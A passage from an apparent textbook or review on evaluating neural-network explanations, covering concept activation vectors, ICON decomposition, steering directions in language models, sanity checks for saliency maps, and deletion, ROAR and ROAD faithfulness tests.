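The comparison pictures also affect the meaning of a CAV. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and made CAVs for the signs that dermatologists look for. With random skin images for comparison, the classifiers behind these CAVs were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing would give about 50%. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%. For possible shortcuts, such as rulers and dark corners, accuracy was 80–90%. If accuracy is low, the CAV may not represent the concept, so accuracy is worth checking before the TCAV score.

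### Different layers and positions

A CAV belongs to one layer, and the result can differ at another. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, the concept "cross" appeared to count for a class at one layer and against it at the next. In a standard photograph classifier, "striped" counted towards "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but appeared to make no difference at earlier ones. Classifiers could detect stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested, so a lack of information about stripes doesn't explain the disagreement.

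Nicolson and colleagues also prove that CAVs at two layers can have exactly the same effect only if the part of the network between the layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly along the CAV. This is unlikely in a real network, so scores at different layers test different versions of the concept. Complete disagreement was uncommon in practice, but at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest in 23% of cases with the artificial shapes and in 14% of cases with photographs. Reporting only one layer could hide such disagreement.

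The position of a concept in the example pictures can also matter. For the class "striped triangles on the left", a CAV made from pictures with stripes on the left had a high score, while one made from pictures with stripes on the right often had no significant effect. A user can therefore test whether a network treats an object differently depending on where it appears. But the score can mislead someone whose example pictures all happen to show the concept in the same place.

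### Why more random pictures may not steady the score

The random pictures introduce chance into TCAV, much as the random altered copies do in LIME. One run might give a concept a score of 0.7 and the next 0.5. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026; first released in 2025) worked out how this variation depends on the number of random pictures, $N$.

They keep the concept pictures fixed and let $N$ grow. If $\beta_N$ is the CAV before it is scaled to length 1, and $\beta_\infty$ is the direction it settles on, then under mild conditions

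$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures, so using ten times as many cuts it to a tenth. The variance of a single picture's sensitivity shrinks at the same rate. The CAVs behaved roughly as predicted in experiments with images, tables, text, and models that combine images and text.

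The TCAV score, however, often stopped improving after a modest number of random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to pictures whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose the example above had a fifth zebra with a gradient of (4, −3). With the CAV at (0.6, 0.8), its sensitivity is zero. If the random pictures happen to tilt the CAV to about (0.61, 0.79), the sensitivity is 0.07 and the score is 0.8. If they tilt it the other way, to about (0.59, 0.81), the sensitivity is −0.07 and the score is 0.6. More random pictures make the tilt smaller, but this zebra's sensitivity is still about as likely to be positive as negative, so the score can still be either 0.8 or 0.6.

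They therefore recommend splitting the random pictures across several runs and averaging the scores. If the runs are independent, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Someone who needs a steady CAV rather than a steady score is better off using all the pictures in a single run. For this they recommend finding the direction more simply, by subtracting the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures. Earlier work found this method about 46 times faster than training a classifier.

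### Replacing yes or no with a degree

Splitting up the pictures makes each CAV less accurate. Suppose a picture's true sensitivity is slightly positive, and a CAV based on 400 examples gets the sign right 98% of the time. Under the usual assumptions about random error, CAVs based on 100 examples each would get it right only 84% of the time. Averaging the results from four of them gives a steadier score for that picture, but the score will tend to be about 0.84, closer to the neutral value of 0.5.

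Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose using all the examples for one CAV and making the score less abrupt. They replace each picture's yes or no with a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of pictures in the class, and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of picture $i$'s sensitivity caused by randomness in the CAV. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The user sets $\kappa$. A very large value gives the original TCAV score, and $\kappa = 1$ makes each picture's number an estimate of the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. Another setting gives the same expected result as averaging several runs, and under the paper's assumptions its variance is never larger than the average's.

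The zebra on the borderline now gets about 0.5 whichever way the CAV tilts, which makes TCAV more repeatable. But the new score depends on how large each sensitivity is relative to its own random error, so a weak effect can still count as much as a strong one. Suppose the CAV's two numbers have independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $\kappa = 1$, the four original zebras get 0.96, 0.81, 0.98 and 0.19. The third gets the highest score even though its sensitivity is only 0.14, because its random error is also very small.

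Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on ten attributes and ten species in a collection of bird photographs, redrawing the examples 250 times for each setting. The scores varied less, and the ranking of the concepts barely changed. They also defined each attribute's direction in two ways, by pooling all the birds and by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. The resulting scores could differ considerably, because some attributes are much more common in certain species. A CAV can therefore partly represent the species, and a smoother score doesn't correct that.

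### Auditing several concepts at once

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of shared credit by analysing all the concepts together. ICON needs a few hundred examples labelled with every concept and the correct output. It first finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations. It then divides the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts, giving any shared part to the concept with the largest weight, and counts the rest as unexplained. ICON also treats the correct output as a concept, so a property merely correlated with it should get little credit.

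In one test, the researchers trained a network to classify skin lesions using images without a certain microscope artefact. They then audited it with images in which they had added the artefact mostly to melanomas. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, however strongly it was correlated with melanoma. Scores based on CAVs stayed high, and a method based on how well a classifier could detect the artefact gave it up to 12%. When the researchers trained a network on images with the artefact in 90% of the melanomas, ICON gave it 43% at the logit.

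ICON also found a shortcut in a network that used brain scans to predict, with 60.0% accuracy, whether middle-aged and older people were binge drinkers. Sex explained more of the network's output than any other concept, and whether people actually binged explained almost nothing more. When the network was retrained on a subsample in which sex was unrelated to drinking, its accuracy was 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The smaller sample might account for some of the drop, but the result fits ICON's explanation well.

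The unexplained share partly makes up for the need to think of concepts in advance. In a network that estimated age from brain scans, 30 concepts and the person's actual age left about 22% of the variation in the output unexplained. This can mean that a concept is missing or that the network represents one in a non-linear way, but ICON doesn't show which. If a network uses two closely related concepts, the rule for shared variation may attribute some of the weaker one's effect to the stronger one, so a low score doesn't prove that the network ignores a concept. At layers before the output, ICON measures what the activations contain, which is different from what the logit depends on.

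### Concept directions in language models

Researchers now use similar directions to monitor and change what language models write. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers find directions for 500 concepts by asking a model to talk about each word, recording the activations at the end of the request, and subtracting the average activations for 100 unrelated words. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations during later processing is called steering. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports steering towards particular languages, subjects and styles. In most of its detection tasks, concept vectors from small models also did better than prompting GPT-4o to look for the concept. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions for character traits, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Anthropic's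 *assistant axis* is a single direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to the role of a helpful assistant.

Steering is a more direct test than a TCAV score because researchers can see how the text changes when they add a direction. A change shows that the direction can affect the output, but doesn't prove that the model relies on it in ordinary use. A direction that steers well may also be poor at detecting the concept. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), directions learned by fine-tuning detected concepts only slightly better than random directions did, though even the random ones did far better than guessing. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) argues that concepts such as sentiment take many forms in language and need several dimensions. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the model instead learns a direction for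 each concept during training and uses it to make predictions, so nobody has to estimate the direction afterwards.

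## Saliency maps of randomized networks: the 2018 sanity checks and the dispute over them

The permutation test for TCAV trains CAVs on shuffled labels to see what scores arise by chance. Adebayo and colleagues applied similar reasoning to saliency maps. A trained network differs from an untrained one of the same design only in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a map looks the same after random numbers replace the weights, it can't explain what the network learned. It also can't help anyone find faults in the network, because it would look the same with or without them.

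If a model is a weighted sum of pixels, its gradient is the list of weights, so changing the weights always changes the saliency map. In a deep network, changing the weights may not change the map, particularly if the method alters the gradient as it passes back through the layers.

### Randomising the weights

In the main version of the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights nearest the output with small random numbers and redrew the map. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights were left. Another version randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact, to find out which layers a map depended on.

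"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, by randomizing its weights in 17 steps. It also tested two smaller kinds of network, one convolutional and one not, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing).

They compared the old and new maps using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values. For photographs, they added two measures of visual similarity. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and the other measure compares the directions of their edges. When they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, all the measures were close to 0, as expected.

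### Shuffling the labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until its predictions matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorising the images, and on new images it did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared the network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

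"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a network trained on these produces the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps can't have been explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis. The paper reports this test only for small networks that classify digits and clothing, so it gives no direct evidence about photographs.

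### Which maps changed

The plain gradient's maps changed substantially in both tests. SmoothGrad's maps also changed when the labels were shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing too, though that result depends partly on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the failing methods' maps did.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's, failed. Their maps showed no change no matter how many layers were random. Shuffling the labels did change Guided Backpropagation's maps, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the prediction, which would probably look reasonable to a viewer.

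Part of the weight-randomization result came from a programming error. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept these maps identical even after the early layers were randomized. In the paper's own tests, Guided Backpropagation's maps did change when the early layers were randomized, but not when only the last layer was. That alone counts against the method, because the last layer turns activations into logits and so determines which class the model predicts.

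In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, and the absolute values stayed highly correlated with those in the original maps. But the signs were scrambled, so the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A viewer looking at a one-colour map, which doesn't show signs, could easily miss the difference between a trained network and a partly randomized one.

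### Why the picture stays visible

Multiplying by the input explains much of this. Suppose a pixel on a digit has a brightness of 0.9 and a background pixel has 0.1. One random network gives them gradients of 0.4 and −0.7, so the products are 0.36 and −0.07. Another gives gradients of −0.5 and 0.6, so the products are −0.45 and 0.06. In both networks, the background pixel has the gradient of larger magnitude, but the digit pixel has the product of larger magnitude. Although the signs differ between the networks, a map of absolute values shows a bright digit for both.

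Adebayo and colleagues found the same when they multiplied real images by random numbers. The effect was strongest for MNIST, where the background is exactly zero and stays zero regardless of the network.

The saliency map of an untrained convolutional network can also show an image's edges. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a one-layer network that slides a small filter over the image and adds up the positive results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a patch of plain sky, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same score. At the edge of a bird, some are active and others aren't, so the scores vary and the outline shows up.

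"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector. Of the methods tested, Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most like that output, and these were also the methods that failed the weight-randomization test. Edges often fall on the object that the label names, so a viewer who already expects the network to use that object will tend to see its outline as confirmation.

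### Black pixels and missing signs

In *A Note About Local Explanation Methods*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan had helped to invent, against an early version of the study. About 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients must give these pixels a score of zero, whatever the weights, and the rank correlation counts the ties as agreement. If two maps share zeros at half of their pixels and have unrelated positive scores at the rest, their correlation is about 0.86, and if they share zeros at 80%, it is about 0.98.

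When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at around 0.4. They showed that the remaining correlation also came from the multiplication. Two maps made by multiplying an image of a digit by random numbers had an average correlation of 0.42. When they restored the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

They also pointed out that a randomised network's scores, unlike a trained network's, add up to almost zero, and that this difference disappears when software rescales the map's brightness.

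Sundararajan and Taly's reply is convincing about the correlation scores, and the final version of the 2018 study reports them both with and without signs. The reply is less helpful about how the maps look. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people look at the map rather than the scores, and they don't claim to have shown that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy.

### How a map can ignore the last layer

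Sixt and colleagues tested more methods that change the rules of the backward pass, using 200 images per network. DeepLIFT passed, but most of the methods failed, including common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the older method that Concept Relevance Propagation builds on.

They could prove why several of the methods failed. These methods pass back only positive amounts, so each layer multiplies the signal by a table of numbers with no negatives. Suppose each layer turns a signal $(a, b)$ into $(2a + b,\; a + 2b)$. The signal from the "cat" logit starts as (1, 0), and the signal from the "dog" logit starts as (0, 1).

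| Layers passed | Signal from "cat" | Signal from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) |

After three layers the two signals have almost the same proportions, and after a dozen nobody could tell them apart. Only the proportions matter, because software rescales the map. On a 16-layer photograph classifier, one form of LRP produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT avoids this because it lets positive and negative amounts affect each other.

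Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that it partly reconstructs the image, and that this has nothing to do with the network's decision. A unit is active only if its weights point broadly in the same direction as the image. For a two-pixel image (1, 0), units with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) are both active, and adding their weights gives (1.2, 0), a brighter copy of the image. With enough random units, the parts of the weights perpendicular to the image cancel in the same way. Guided Backpropagation adds up active units roughly like this, because it discards the negative signals that would otherwise cancel the resemblance to the image.

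Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend this account to LRP and related methods. They also found that the maps are not completely insensitive to the network's weights. When they set most of the weights in the top layers to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. A trained network's map of a bird kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches behind it, which a random network's map kept. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show what information from the image the network uses, rather than how much each pixel counts towards the prediction. That may be right, but it is much less than most people would infer from a map labelled "boxer".

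### When the digit is all there is to see

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images could have caused the failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should use the digit, and a random one can hardly respond to anything else. A good method might therefore draw similar maps for both. ImageNet photographs often have the same problem, since many show one object in the middle. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses.

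So they designed tasks in which a trained network should depend on different parts of the image than a random network does. In one task, they chose half of the MNIST digits at random, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell which digits were incomplete. For a complete digit, Guided Backpropagation's map of this network was clearly different from its map of a random one. In another task, some images had a rectangle or a circle added to the digit. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to identify the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it had learned to identify.

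They also pasted together pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. A network fine-tuned on these pairs was about 77% accurate. With both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, its maps highlighted the espresso, while maps from a random network highlighted both pictures. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer either method on these tasks.

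Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from a handful of examples, which the 2018 study warned against. Their result also doesn't contradict the finding about the last layer. They compared a trained network with one whose weights were all random, so the early layers differed too, and Guided Backpropagation is sensitive to those layers. It could highlight the espresso because the early and middle layers had learned to filter out baboons. In a network with labels for both, it might well produce the same map for either label, as it did for the cat and the dog in the Grad-CAM study.

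Their experiments do show that a verdict from one dataset may not hold for another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* reports something similar for networks that locate objects as well as name them, where the result depended more on the network than on the saliency method.

### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between the weight randomization test and a blurring test. For the blurring test, they blurred the regions that each map scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell, using 1,000 photographs and three networks. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did substantially better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, while the randomization test had ranked the two groups in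 the opposite order.

Binder and colleagues blame this partly on the similarity measures. SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores in a patch of each map, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A program that ignored the network and printed new random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients of deep networks behave a lot like noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

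They also argue that a faithful map shouldn't always change much when the later layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the later layers can't use it, whether they are trained or random. The lake should get a low score in both cases, and this alone makes the maps similar.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and one group is five times as active as the other. By a theorem in the paper, if the strong group raises the unit's activation, the weak group has only about a 6% chance of raising it by more. So the regions that activate the early layers most strongly will usually dominate the output, even through random weights. Zheng and colleagues dispute this explanation of the results because they got nearly the same maps from the weakest 10% of active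 units in the higher layers as from the strongest 10%.

Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, many of its 1,000 logits hardly changed, so a saliency map that changed completely would have been wrong.

Binder and colleagues advise using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, and never to rank methods that pass. This seems right, but the blurring result is not enough to defend Guided Backpropagation, because in a photograph of a single object, blurring the object's edges will lower the correct class's probability whether or not the map has anything to do with that class. Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that blurring creates implausible images, much as randomising creates implausible networks.

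### Repairing the test, and repairing the maps

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove these flaws. One of their two new versions of the test averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. It also randomises the network from the input upwards, so that no learned features remain below the randomised layers. The averaging made gradient methods look considerably worse and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. But the gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounts for a small part of the original differences.

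The other version doesn't compare the maps directly. It measures how disorderly each one is, using the entropy $\xi$ of its scores, and calculates the relative increase when all the weights become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map of it should be more disorderly. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. No method did best on every task, and random scores still sometimes ranked above real methods, including Grad-CAM.

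Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, depending on the task and the methods compared, and the entropy version scored between 0.55 and 0.74. The improvement is modest, and it is hard to rely much on a ranking from either test. All ten methods, including Guided Backpropagation, changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so they all passed by the yes-or-no standard.

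Gupta and Arora (2019) changed the maps instead. They compute a map for every possible label and make the labels compete for each pixel, which helps existing methods pass both of the 2018 tests. Competition should remove whatever the maps have in common, such as the outline of the object, and bring out the differences between classes.

Researchers still use the original weight-randomization test. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that identifies crop diseases, using 40 images from the network's apple classes. The table gives the average rank correlation between the original saliency map and the new one as more layers became random.

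| Random layers | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| And the next group of blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its map comes from simple image structure. Binder and colleagues' argument suggests a milder reading, that part of the map legitimately stays the same because the early layers are intact. Either way, SmoothGrad's ranking of pixels stayed mostly the same without the trained classifier, so the map is a poor guide to why the network chose one disease over another.

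The choice of similarity measure can still change whether a method passes the check. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image network that produces its own explanations. After full randomisation, its old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but their top tenths of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is almost always high for smooth maps with no negative scores. If two patches score 5 and 6 in one map and 6 and 5 in the other, the cosine is 0.98 although the order has reversed.

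### What passing and failing show

Failing the sanity check is informative if the randomisation really changed the output. When the last layer is random, the logits are meaningless, so a map that stays the same can't explain why the network predicted one class over another. The map may still be useful for other tasks, and Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where finding simple local features may be enough. But Guided Backpropagation isn't a reliable way to learn why a network classified an image as a husky rather than a wolf.

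Passing the tests shows much less than failing them. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, and a reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the 2018 study, had already described them as useful initial checks rather than a final measure of quality. A map of random numbers passes. The plain gradient also passes, yet in Shah and colleagues' experiment it highlighted a meaningless square as well as the digit. Passing is not always necessary either, since a faithful map should change little if the randomised network still computes much the same thing.

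Inferring how similar two networks are from their maps is also risky. *Playing the network backward* (2026) traced the routes signals take through a network and compared them before and after randomisation. Across images, the similarity of the routes was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps.

Researchers have since extended the comparison with randomized networks beyond saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's activations into parts that people or other models can try to label. In many settings, the parts extracted from random, untrained language models scored about as well on the usual interpretability measures as those from trained ones. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely including a randomized model for comparison.

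## Removing the highlighted pixels: deletion tests and what they measure

A saliency map that changes when the network is randomised may still highlight the wrong pixels. A more direct check is to remove the highlighted pixels and run the network again. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this check into two scores, deletion and insertion, which researchers still use. They wanted to avoid comparing maps with boxes people had drawn around objects, because that would penalise a faithful map of a network that recognises cars by the road beneath them.

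### Two curves and the areas under them

The deletion test removes pixels in batches, starting with those the map scores highest, and records the probability of the class after each batch. The insertion test starts from a degraded image, such as a blurred copy, and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Each test produces a curve of probabilities $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_n$, and the score is the area under it:

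$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

A good map should have a small deletion area, because the probability falls early, and a large insertion area, because it recovers early.

Suppose a photograph has five patches, and a network's probability for "wolf" is 0.05 plus a fixed amount for each visible patch: 0.45 for snow, 0.20 for ears, 0.10 for the muzzle, 0.10 for trees and nothing for sky. A map ranks the patches in that order. The second row gives the average over all possible orders.

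| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map's order | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.475 |

Restoring the patches in the map's order gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90, for an insertion area of 0.675. Random order scores 0.475, as in the deletion test, because removing two random patches leaves the same kind of picture as restoring three. The scores match only if both tests fill missing patches with the same thing.

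A map can beat random order and still rank regions wrongly. One that wrongly ranked the ears above the snow would have a deletion area of 0.325, still far better than the 0.475 for random order. The scores also depend only on the ranking, so they don't measure whether the map gave snow the right amount of credit.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the tests to compare their own method, RISE, with LIME and Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs. For one standard network, RISE had the smallest deletion area (0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM) and the largest insertion area. But the deletion test favours RISE, as it did ConEx, because RISE scores pixels by blacking out random parts of the picture and recording the class probability.

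### Lost evidence or a strange picture?

As with LIME's greyed-out patches, the probability may fall because the altered picture looks strange rather than because evidence was lost. The shape of the altered region can also create new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the restored pixels form an oval on a plain background, a network may classify the picture as a balloon. They therefore used a blurred background for insertion. For deletion they still replaced pixels with a constant colour, because networks could often fill in small blurred regions from the surroundings.

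Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a network's accuracy falls because the altered pictures are unfamiliar. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.7% accuracy to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to name the object was still there, so most of the first network's fall came from its unfamiliarity with such pictures.

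Their remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), was to remove the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, train five new networks from scratch, and measure the networks' average accuracy. The more accuracy drops, the better the map scores. The table gives the results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
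| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

The three basic methods did worse than random order here, and worse than or about the same as random order on datasets of birds and food. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Squaring each map before averaging helped a lot, as did VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average.

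The basic methods did poorly partly because of the signs of their scores. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stayed in the picture longest. When they squared the scores, which ranks pixels by the size of their scores regardless of sign, the basic methods did slightly better than random. This suggests that gradients contain some information about which pixels matter.

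### What retraining measures instead

Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a network identifies wolves only by snow, and a map correctly highlights the snow. A new network trained without the snow can learn to use the ears instead, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are redundant, accuracy may not reveal a good ranking until all of them are removed, so they test several levels of removal.

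Their defence of retraining has a related weakness. They made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

But the original model probably did use those 12 features. All 16 contained the same source of noise, and a linear model can use one feature to cancel the noise in another. If one feature is signal plus noise and a second is the noise alone, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. The second feature contains no information about the label by itself, but the model's predictions get worse without it. A faithful explanation of the original model should therefore mark it as important, and ROAR would give that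 explanation a worse score as a result.

The size of the removed regions matters too. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so removing scattered pixels destroys little information, while removing a solid block can take away the whole object. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods removed whole objects. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels highlighted by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or Deep SHAP did not lower accuracy on small photographs until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth blobs, did well, and the paper's own method did about as well once its maps were smoothed.

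Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring a map often improves its ROAR score, even though blurring it without consulting the network can't add information about the network. Blurrier maps tended to score better on all three image datasets they tested. A high ROAR score can therefore mean that a map covers the object well, which an object detector could do without knowing anything about the network being explained.

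### More natural replacements

The hole left by the missing pixels can also reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that must decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so the hole appears on the same side. A retrained network can then predict the answer from the hole's position, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the map gets a bad score.

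They describe the problem using mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the shape of the removed region and $x'$ the image after filling:

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the removed region. The third term would cancel the second if the filled image didn't reveal that shape, but filling the region with solid black reveals it completely, which makes the third term zero. In the left-or-right example with equally common classes, the second term is one bit, enough to determine the label.

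Rong and colleagues therefore fill each hole with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus a little noise, to make the hole's outline hard to detect. Their test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), ranks methods more consistently whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first. It also gives similar results with or without retraining, and skipping retraining cuts computation by up to 99%. ROAD is a clear improvement on replacing pixels with black and is more practical than ROAR. However, Song and colleagues found that it also tends to favour blurry maps.

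Even with a good replacement, deletion and insertion can favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that deletion begins near the original image, while insertion begins far from it. Deletion tends to favour maps that concentrate their scores in a few places, and insertion tends to favour maps that spread them more widely. The paper prefers deletion, on which its own method does best. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes combining rankings from many settings, which makes it harder to pick a favourable test but doesn't remove a bias that all the tests share.

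### Seven methods on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much these choices matter for a medical classifier. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each of one breast, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained the classifier on 792 samples, used 114 for validation and tested the explanations on the remaining 116. The classifier was a transformer, a network that divides a scan into patches and combines information from them using a mechanism called attention. It was right 57% of the time.

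The seven saliency methods were Grad-CAM, a variant called HiResCAM, and five methods that use the network's attention weights, most of them together with gradients. Poolpol and colleagues removed patches in steps of 5%, in four ways. They made the patches extremely dark, extremely bright, or equal to the darkest value in the scan, or they used attention masking, which stops the network from using the patches. The table gives the deletion areas for four of the saliency methods and for random order; a smaller area is better.

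| Method | Extremely dark | Darkest value in scan | Extremely bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With extremely dark patches, no method was clearly better than random order. All the areas were close to one third, which is roughly the average expected with three classes if the network got no information from the scans. A few dark patches were probably enough to ruin the prediction wherever they were. With attention masking, the same maps were clearly better than random order, so someone who tried only dark patches might have concluded that none of the methods worked.

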